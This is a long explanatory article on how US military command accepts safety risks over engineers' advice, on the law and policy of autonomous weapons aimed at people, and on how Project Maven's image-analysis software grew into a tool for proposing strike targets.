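# How military command overrules safety engineers, and how autonomous systems come to be used against people

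## Who decides whether a weapon is safe enough to use?

Before a military puts a weapon into use, safety engineers (the term here includes test staff who do the same work) look for ways it could unintentionally hurt people, including its own crew, friendly troops and nearby civilians. They judge whether these hazards are under acceptable control, but they seldom decide whether the weapon goes into use. That decision belongs to officials and officers who are also responsible for the budget, the timetable and sometimes a war. They can order a system into service, or give it a new task, against a safety engineer's advice. The gravest new task is to attack people with a system built and tested to attack machines.

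"The military overruled its engineers" can describe three different situations. In the first, an engineer puts an objection on record and someone with the authority to do so decides against it. In the second, a warning exists but nobody in authority acts on it, or even reads it. In the third, a system's mandate, meaning the tasks and targets it is approved for, grows step by step without any engineer objecting on record. These situations need different remedies, because a right of veto would help an engineer whose objection was rejected but would not stop a mandate from growing when no engineer objects.

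The United States publishes a system safety standard for every kind of military equipment and a directive on weapons that select their own targets.

### Advisers and signatories

In a US weapons project, the programme manager (PM) is the government official who must deliver the system and answer for its cost, schedule and performance. The safety engineers work under the PM. In the Department of Defense's instruction on engineering in defence programmes, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the lead systems engineer is "working for the PM" when bringing safety engineering into the design, and "will advise the PM" on major technical risks.

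For large programmes, a team also assesses the technical risks before the main milestones and before production. The team should come from outside the programme office and its chain of command. Under the instruction, the official who approves the milestone must consider the result but does not have to act on it. Smaller programmes do not need this assessment.

In a formal step called risk acceptance, a named official agrees on record to field a system despite a known hazard. The commander who wants the system also has a place in the process, through a "user representative", a command or agency that acts for the units concerned. This representative takes part at the same rank as the official who accepts the risk.

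### From hazard to signature

The method behind that signature is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The department has amended the standard but does not appear to have replaced it. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a successor, MIL-STD-882F, according to slides in the archive of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). The classes and definitions below come from the 2012 text.

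The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a "mishap", which is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. It is therefore a mishap if an automatic gun shoots a friendly soldier, but not if it shoots the person its operators wanted to shoot, whether or not that decision was right.

The engineers assign each hazard a severity category and a probability level, which together determine its risk level. "Catastrophic" hazards could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. There is no higher category for hazards that could kill many people. "Critical" hazards could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. "Marginal" hazards could lead to lost working days, and "negligible" ones would not. The probability levels run from "frequent" down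 to "improbable", with a separate level for hazards that the designers have eliminated.

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

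Who can accept a risk depends on its level. An Air Force briefing in NDIA (2014) quotes the department's rule as of November 2013. The programme manager accepts medium and low risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts serious risks. The component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a military service, accepts high risks. The two upper tiers were still in use in 2023, when the Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a safety rule for one of its acquisition centres, called for a database of the high and serious risks that these officials had accepted. The user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but the standard does not require the safety engineer's concurrence.

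Suppose that an automatic gun defends a base against drones, and that its software might mistake a friendly helicopter for an attacking drone in certain light and fire. The hazard is catastrophic because people would die. The safety engineer rates the error occasional, defined as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item", so the risk is high and the file goes to the component acquisition executive. The manufacturer's analysts think the error is unlikely but possible, which makes it remote. The risk is then serious, and the programme executive officer can sign. If somebody then persuades the team that the error is improbable, the risk falls to medium, and the programme manager, who answers for the schedule, can sign for the same unaltered gun without the user's formal concurrence.

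The department prefers to settle the argument with measured failure rates, and generally takes "improbable" to mean less than one in a million. A tester would need about three million trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an error is below one in a million per trial. Few weapons get anywhere near that many trials, so engineers who lack figures use the verbal definitions instead, and two honest people can easily differ by one level. The arrangement also gives anyone who wants to keep the decision close to the programme a reason to argue for the lower rating, though arguing for it is not proof of bad faith.

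"Acceptable risk" is defined as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". No rule sets a failure rate above which a weapon counts as unsafe. An engineer who calls a risk unacceptable is therefore advising the official not to accept it, and the procedure often allows the official to accept it anyway.

To get that signature, the programme's engineers must try remedies in a set order. They should design the hazard out if they can. If they can't, they should try altering the design to reduce the risk, then adding protective devices, then adding warnings, and finally using signs, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on this last group alone, which discourages command from accepting a system with a known, serious fault on the promise that well-trained operators will make up for it.

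The programme must also keep a tracking system that records every hazard, its ratings, the remedies and the acceptances. If experience in the field shows that a risk is higher than people thought, somebody has to accept it again. But the minimum required entries don't include an engineer's dissent from the final rating, so a dispute that the engineer lost before the rating was recorded may leave little trace.

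### Software that acts without a human check

Engineers can estimate hardware's failure rate from past experience, but nobody can do this for software, so they rate how much control the software has instead. "Autonomous" software, the top category, controls hardware that could cause harm, with no dependable way to detect a fault and intervene before an accident. With "semi-autonomous" software, independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Lower categories include software whose commands need something or someone else to complete them, and "influential" software, which supplies information for an operator's decision.

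The control category and the severity of the hazard together determine an index from 1 to 5, which sets how much checking the programme must do. Autonomous software with a catastrophic hazard has index 1, so the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Influential software with a catastrophic hazard has index 3, and the programme does not have to analyse its design or code. Decision-support systems, which find or rank targets for a human to approve, would presumably fall in the lower categories, but that makes sense only if the human really checks the targets.

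A programme can skip the tasks for index 1, but it must then record the software's contribution as high risk. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the tasks or prepare the case for accepting a high risk. A senior official may then accept that risk without the evidence the tasks would have produced.

### Weapons that select their own targets

In the safety standard, "autonomous" means that nothing can reliably intervene in time, while in US weapons policy the word's meaning depends on who chose the target. The policy's definition comes from the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and in 2026 it ordered its staff to revise it again.

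An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" means attack.) Some of these systems are operator-supervised, meaning that a person watches while the weapon picks its targets and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may do other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking potential targets, timing the shot, or steering itself over the last part of its flight (terminal guidance).

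Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on what counts as a specific group of targets. An operator who picks out one column of enemy tanks has chosen a specific group, and so has used a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator who sends the same munition to look for any tank of a particular model has used an autonomous weapon, because a model is not a specific group. The difference between the two uses can be a single setting. The terms are still in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. The directive also excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion seems to cover software that proposes targets on a screen but controls no weapon.

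Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, designers must build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a human to confirm every target. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, after which it may operate on its own.

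Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before fielding, it needs three approvals again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Over the two rounds, these officials verify, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to non-targets, that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The Pentagon's operational test office judges whether the systems it oversees have met the testing standards and has a seat on the working group that supports the review, but its approval is not one of the three required.

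An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. A later version needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets are so different that it falls outside the original approval. Switching an autonomous weapon from vehicles to people would surely count. Commanders in the field must also get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires it.

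Whether it does so in practice is hard to establish. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought that the rewrite, with its flowchart and working group, had made a vague procedure usable without adding major new limits. But Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review in the directive's first seven years. In January 2023, a Pentagon official would not tell campaigners whether any had done so since. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required that the defence committees be notified within 30 days of any change to the directive, and that they receive a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

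### What escapes the review

Many weapons never go to the three officials for review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt whatever they attack, so a drone that guides itself onto a person an operator has chosen needs no senior review. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, or protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as they select only materiel targets. Materiel means military equipment, such as missiles, drones and vehicles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as electronic attack, against equipment are also exempt. Exempting defensive guns makes sense because a person has no time to pick out each missile in a salvo. But the wording doesn't require the equipment to be unoccupied, so an aircraft with a pilot in it still counts as materiel.

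The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed platforms without senior review, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Neither the 2012 text nor the 2023 text forbids autonomous weapons that attack people. Both require senior review for such weapons, and the review may approve them. *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a commentary from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), therefore overstated the policy when it summed it up as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men."

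So the change from "humans" to "materiel" had very little effect on which weapons are exempt. Other edits in 2023 mattered more. The exemption now extends to the defence of uncrewed vehicles, which the 2012 text did not mention. The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from starting to choose targets by themselves if the radio link failed. The 2023 text does not mention lost links. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous ones, which covers some of the same cases but depends on intent.

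In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, may waive the senior review. The 2012 version of the clause named three officials, joined by "and", who could request a waiver, and it did not allow the legal review to be waived. The Department of Defense's 2023 text names four officials, joined by "or", so any one of them can apparently ask alone, and it drops the exception for legal review. A separate paragraph still requires the military services to review the legality of every such weapon, and the waiver does not cover the duties to test it. A waiver does remove the step at which three senior people verify that the testing was good enough. The clause does not define urgent need or set a date on which a waiver lapses.

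### Reliability, law and conscience

Engineers and companies object to weapons on different grounds, and the grounds determine which of these procedures can address the objection. Those who object on grounds of reliability claim that the system will too often fail to do what its users want, by misidentifying things or by continuing to attack when it should stop. Hazard ratings, test programmes and the senior review exist to deal with such claims, which can be answered with evidence. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, gave largely this reason for refusing to allow the model in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he granted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence.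 On its face, this objection would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough.

Commanders can also answer a reliability objection without new evidence, by deciding that the current error rate is good enough. The 2023 directive allows for this. According to its glossary, minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so an engineer cannot win the argument just by showing that the weapon would be safer switched off.

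A legal objection is a claim that a use would break the law even if the weapon worked perfectly. For example, a drone strike that hits exactly the people its operators chose is unlawful if they chose civilians. A lawyer does this review, and no official can formally accept a legal problem, because the services may support only weapons that are consistent with applicable law. The two kinds of objection can overlap. If a test shows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the result is evidence of poor reliability and also a reason to doubt that anyone could use the weapon lawfully in a town.

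An engineer may object on grounds of conscience that a machine should not choose which person to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier and lawyers have cleared it. Human Rights Watch rightly lists ethical concerns about these weapons separately from legal ones. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) concern how to build and run a system, and nothing on the senior reviewers' list covers whether anyone ought to build it. This gives an engineer with a moral objection a motive to phrase it as a technical one, which at least gets a rating and a signature. But if the next test goes well, it will resolve the technical objection, and there will be no record of the moral one.

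## What changes when an autonomous system is aimed at people instead of machines?

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, the set of sensor readings its designers have defined as a target. The profile can be the radio signal a radar station emits, or a warship's shape, sound or infrared image. Civilians own very few things that look or sound like these, and a radar remains military equipment between the weapon's launch and its strike. But a soldier has the same outline as a farmer and gives off the same heat. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing and why, and a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering.

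The engineering change can look small. In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that many remote-controlled weapons already find and track targets by themselves, and thought that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would be enough to let them fire by themselves too. One of its examples was the sentry guns at certain borders and bases, which identified people automatically but, as far as the ICRC knew, still waited for an operator to authorise the shot. But tests showing that a gun recognises incoming rockets provide no evidence on whether it recognises a person who is surrendering.

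### Why the same software does worse in a crowd

As an example with invented numbers, suppose software examines images of 1,000 people in a town, 50 of whom are combatants. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 45 combatants and about 48 civilians, so about half of its flags are wrong.

Now suppose that the software looks for tanks, with the same two error rates, among 50 vehicles of which 40 are tanks. It flags 36 tanks and, on average, half of one other vehicle, so about 99 per cent of its flags are right. The difference comes entirely from how common the targets are. If *p* is the share of true targets in the group, *s* the share of them that the software catches and *f* the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, then

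share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the town *p* is 0.05, and among the vehicles it is 0.8. The last row of the table adds a stretch of front line that most civilians have left.

| Invented setting | Number present | True targets | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a town | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
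| Vehicles, mostly tanks | 50 | 40 | 36 | about 0.5 | 99% |
| People on a front line | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 5 | 99% |

A commander who hears that the system was right 99 per cent of the time in vehicle trials would badly overestimate how well it would perform in the town. To match that figure there, the software would have to wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,500, instead of one in 20. Requiring two separate images to agree would help a lot if the errors were independent. The software would then catch 81 per cent of the combatants, and about 94 per cent of its flags would be right. But the errors usually aren't independent, because a shovel that looks like a rifle in the first image is likely to look like one in the second.

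The example gives the software the same error rates for people as for tanks, which is probably generous. It also ignores enemies who disguise themselves and civilians standing beside a real target. But it also leaves out that a human may check a flag before anyone shoots, and that good intelligence can direct the software to a building where most of the people are combatants.

The front-line row also overstates the software's accuracy, because it counts every combatant as a lawful target. If 90 of those 900 soldiers had surrendered or were lying wounded, and the software flagged them as often as the others, then 81 of the 810 flags counted as correct would be on people whom nobody may attack. So the software has the most trouble with civilians in the town and with surrendered or wounded soldiers at the front.

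### Whom an attacker may lawfully shoot

Under the principle of distinction, a basic rule of the law of war, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The law also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are wounded, sick or surrendering.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but stealing them to help the enemy is direct participation in hostilities and makes the civilian a lawful target for as long as that participation lasts. A camera would record the same act in both cases. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which many states have joined, a person must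 be presumed to be a civilian when there is doubt.

Identifying who may lawfully be attacked was already difficult when people reviewed every strike. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, discusses "signature strikes", in which drone crews attack people based on patterns in their behaviour. Critics objected that these patterns did not match the legal definitions of who may be attacked. Article 36 doubts that anyone can adequately encode ideas such as "direct participation in hostilities" in an algorithm.

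Surrender is no easier to encode, because no single gesture signals it everywhere. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that interpret a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a weapon. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help. A system using a simple profile might classify that movement towards enemy lines as an advance.

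All of this is harder because the user of an autonomous weapon must judge its targets when switching it on, whereas a soldier with a rifle judges at the moment of firing. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This is feasible when the target is a radar or a warship, because its legal status rarely changes in the meantime. When the targets are people, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation without a significant risk of violations. It adds that using such weapons in swarms, if they could not recognise surrender or injury, might break the separate ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

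The legal distinction between targeting people and targeting machines is not clear-cut, however. Under the law, tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature". Other objects, such as a hotel where troops are sleeping or a civilian lorry taking soldiers to the front, qualify only through their location, purpose or current use. A weapon with a target profile for such lorries could also hit families fleeing in similar ones. And a tank has a crew, so a weapon that selects only materiel can still kill people. An engineer can more usefully ask whether the target's legal status will stay the same from activation to impact, which it usually will for military equipment but often won't for people.

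### The precedent of landmines

Mines are the oldest weapons that work in this way. Once someone lays a mine, whoever or whatever sets off its sensor becomes the target. The ICRC therefore classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States began to restrict sea mines in 1907, with a convention that required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

Governments first tried to limit the harm from land mines without banning them. They agreed on a protocol in 1980, found it too weak, and in 1996 adopted a stricter version with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine may stay active. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that such precautions would never be enough for anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, and banned them in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, also known as the Ottawa Convention. No such ban exists for anti-vehicle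 mines.

A pressure plate that reacts to a footstep reacts the same way to a soldier and a child. A plate that needs the weight of a vehicle isn't set off by people on foot, and on a military road in wartime much of what passes over it may well be military, but a bus can set it off too. In December 2021 the ICRC (2021) regretted that states had again failed to agree on measures against the harm that mines other than anti-personnel mines do to civilians, which it called "long-standing and well documented". Many governments were willing to give up anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and the fact that anti-vehicle mines remain legal does not show that they are safe for civilians.

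Several other treaties protect people more strictly than objects, though often for a different reason. States banned lasers designed to blind people and bullets that explode inside the body because of the suffering they cause. Lasers and explosive ammunition for use against equipment remain legal. The treaty on cluster munitions is more relevant to autonomous weapons. It exempts a weapon only if it meets several conditions, including that it has fewer than ten submunitions and that each can detect and attack a single "target object". Legal commentators take "object" to mean a vehicle or other equipment.

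Mines are an imperfect comparison for modern drones. A mine can kill decades after a war has ended, whereas a drone's battery runs down. A drone's camera also collects far more information than a mine's pressure plate. The mine ban is good evidence that states can write a workable rule based on what triggers a weapon, but much weaker evidence about how many mistakes a camera-guided weapon would make.

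The ban has not held everywhere either. The ICRC credits it with a vast fall in the number of victims, but adds that military powers are reluctant to renounce these mines before their potential adversaries do. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty, citing the Russian military threat. Their governments thought they might need the mines more than before, even though the mines had become no better at telling soldiers from civilians.

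### The Red Cross proposal

Since May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states to draw a similar line for autonomous weapons by treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people. All others would remain legal within limits on their targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and a human would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, which the ICRC wrote for the 2026 negotiations, states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

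The proposed ban is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, so the ban would not cover a weapon that steers itself in its final approach to a person an operator has selected. It also would not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender, the Israeli software that proposed people as targets. An army could therefore comply fully with the treaty and still use a great deal of software to find and kill people.

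The case for the ban is partly legal, for the reasons given above, and partly moral. The ICRC argues that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility, and that a human may decide to spare someone even when killing would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that it is less clear which weapons this moral argument covers. People who agree that an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies do not always specify whether they would ban all autonomous weapons, only those that endanger people, or only those aimed at people.

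The ICRC also thinks a ban would be easiest to agree on before armies come to rely on such weapons. In August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed case in which anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly, though they evidently were not counting mines. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because outsiders can rarely tell from the wreckage whether an operator or the software chose the target.

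### Would a machine make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier?

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers already kill the wrong people. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they shoot early because waiting could get them killed. A machine feels none of this, and an army could accept the risk of losing the machine by having it hold its fire.

A former US Army Ranger's account gives this reply some force. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. The men were highly trained, the procedure was sound, and every source agreed, but when he authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a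 ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would welcome it as an adviser but would not let it decide. He argues that autonomous weapons may work in the sky or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but that on a ruined street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He believes this difficulty is permanent, even with more data. His own story cannot establish that, and later AI systems may disprove it.

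The ICRC argues that a machine never fights in place of a human being, because a human always decides to use the weapon. It therefore rejects the usual comparison between the two, and instead compares people who choose each target with people who launch a weapon without knowing whom it will hit. It expects the second group to do worse. This is a better comparison, but the ICRC reasons from how the weapons work and cites no measured results, and its opponents do not seem to have any either. A fair test would have to count wrongful deaths under both arrangements in comparable fighting, and include the people hit while surrendering, whom hardly anybody counts today.

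Both sides could also accept one use of the technology. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, a 2023 proposal, would have weapons check images from ordinary and infrared cameras for signs that a person is wounded, surrendering or unarmed, instead of relying on that person to display a symbol. Software used to hold back attacks in this way could be useful even with a high error rate. If it wrongly classifies a soldier as surrendering, the attacker loses a target, whereas wrongly classifying a civilian as a combatant may get the civilian killed. The enemy could learn to fake the signs, however, and the proposal doesn't show that a weapon with this feature would be safe to send out alone. In the ICRC's view, a technical safeguard does not by itself meet the legal duty to take precautions, and the law may require the attacker to use a weapon that leaves time for a human to intervene if one is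 available and would spare civilians.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty has 128 parties and requires consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In August 2026 the UN secretary general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for negotiations on a binding agreement. They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

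Most governments seemed to agree. In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. The convention's expert group had also finished a report with "elements for an instrument", which could have been the basis for a treaty within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

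The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine had already reported in September that US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in Geneva amending the draft, and that they removed a requirement for a human to verify AI-selected targets before a strike. The agency repeated the claim in a later article, *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relays reporting by the Guardian.

The decisive conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same day, when Russia objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. Five days later the parties agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years drawing up an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not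 accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) described countries as "kicking the can down the road". The opposition was wider than the October vote suggested. According to RBC-Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, and some delegates thought existing law was enough.

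No treaty currently prohibits autonomous weapons that target people specifically, except the mine ban, which binds only the states that remain in it. An engineer who objects to such a weapon can appeal to the general rules on distinction and surrender, but under those rules the attacking side judges, before switching the weapon on, whether its use can comply.

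## How did target-finding software come to be used to select people?

Software can help an army choose whom to attack without controlling any weapons. Such decision-support systems fall outside the Red Cross's proposed ban and, it seems, the Pentagon's senior review. A system that sorts pictures can therefore become one that proposes people to kill, and the senior reviewers would not have to approve the change.

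The US military's Project Maven changed in roughly this way over nine years. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the software proposed people as targets from the start, and early in the war officers almost stopped checking its proposals.

### A tool for watching video

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017, when Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work told a small team to start by automating part of that analysis for the campaign against the Islamic State, working in 90-day sprints. The software would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst.

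Work also planned for the team to move on from video and bring similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas". He did not mention proposing targets or planning strikes in the memo. He said the hurry was needed to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The department's lawyers got a seat on the steering group, but the head of the Pentagon's operational test office got only a copy of the memo and no named seat.

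More than 100 companies came to an industry day where, according to Air University, they were told that the first task was to help analysts cope with the volume of video. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that hiring another 1,000 analysts was not feasible. The project's director, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, told an audience in Washington that analysts were staring at screens for six to 11 hours at a time. AIwire (2017) reported that he wanted to "let the machines do what machines do well". Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that the software was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button".

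Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, told a technology conference that the software would look for 38 classes of objects and might let one analyst do the work of two or three. He also said that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

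*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, reports that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, interviewed Cukor every week for a year. If she is right, much of what later looked like a growing mandate was part of the original plan.

An engineer who might have objected, but who knew only about the analysts' workload, would have tested how often the software missed a truck and had no reason to ask whether someone planning an air strike could rely on it. The secrecy was not complete, though. At the same conference Cukor said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", and a careful listener could have worked out from this that the software might be used to plan strikes.

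### From the analyst's screen to the strike planner's map

The team fielded its first algorithms in Somalia by the end of 2017. It chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not upset many people, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

The software failed at first. It assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off as it found and lost an object, and it marked nearly everything. According to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare, the special operators in Somalia thought the software useless and disconnected it, although an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mentioned strong praise from military users. The team then sent a contractor to work alongside the operators. They adjusted details such as whether to draw a box around a person or cover the person with a coloured blob, which could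 hide a weapon on the shoulder. Eventually the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some of the sceptics changed their minds. Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

The operators' refusal is the clearest objection based on reliability in the published history of Maven. The operators were users, not safety engineers, and their objection took effect immediately because they could switch the software off.

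Cukor thought the military had to field AI before it was ready, because only real use would improve it and teach a new generation to trust it. The Somalia deployment partly supports this view, since the software improved once analysts worked with it. But if an early version marked the wrong person, that person bore the consequences of the experiment. Cukor told his staff not to break the law, but he did not much mind if they broke policy. The Pentagon's hazard ratings and its directive on autonomous weapons are both policy, so his rule did little to protect them.

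Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the early software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His analysis of Somalia, which the casualty-monitoring group Airwars published as *Maven's dawn*, found that harm to civilians increased when the AI arrived. The software may not have caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed in the same years. But the finding does not support Cukor's hope that AI would reduce the number of people US forces killed by mistake.

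The most important extension was to new users, the officers who plan and order operations. Cukor wanted what Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", a map on which AI would place coordinates and attach intelligence to them. Google worked on it but let its contract lapse after a staff protest in 2018. Cukor then turned to Palantir, a US data-analysis company, which built a pilot over about six months. It became Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds on a single screen for those officers. Manson says much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence staff and take AI straight to them. With the new map, a wrong label could become the coordinates of a strike instead of one piece of evidence that an analyst passed to someone else to weigh.

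The war in Ukraine helped to win over the rest of the Pentagon. The United States used Maven to support Ukraine, and although the system still was not good enough, its supporters could argue internally that it was very helpful. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, told Manson that the military could hit under 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after Maven took on large language models. These figures describe capacity and come from one official.

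NATO began using a version of Maven Smart System in spring 2025, and by October ten member countries were seeking to buy it for their own forces. The system now draws on more than 150 data feeds. Manson also learned of at least two secret systems, one for the air and one for the water, in which AI targeting software could find, select and kill targets by itself, which Cukor had said in 2017 would not happen any time soon. The military intends to use these systems to defend Taiwan.

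Manson describes years of resistance to Cukor, some of it from his own team. But no public record appears to show a safety engineer or a department lawyer objecting to the use of Maven for targeting, even though the lawyers had a seat on the steering group from the start. Maven is therefore mainly an example of a mandate that grew without such an objection on record. Somebody may well have objected in a classified meeting, but if so, the objection did not stop any of the publicly known steps.

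### More than 1,000 targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a total it attributes to the Washington Post, and that Maven had generated hundreds of the strike coordinates. By the third week US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, put the total above 6,000, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*. Manson told Hendrix that the total had passed 12,000 by early April. These totals include targets of all kinds, so they do not measure how often the software proposed a person.

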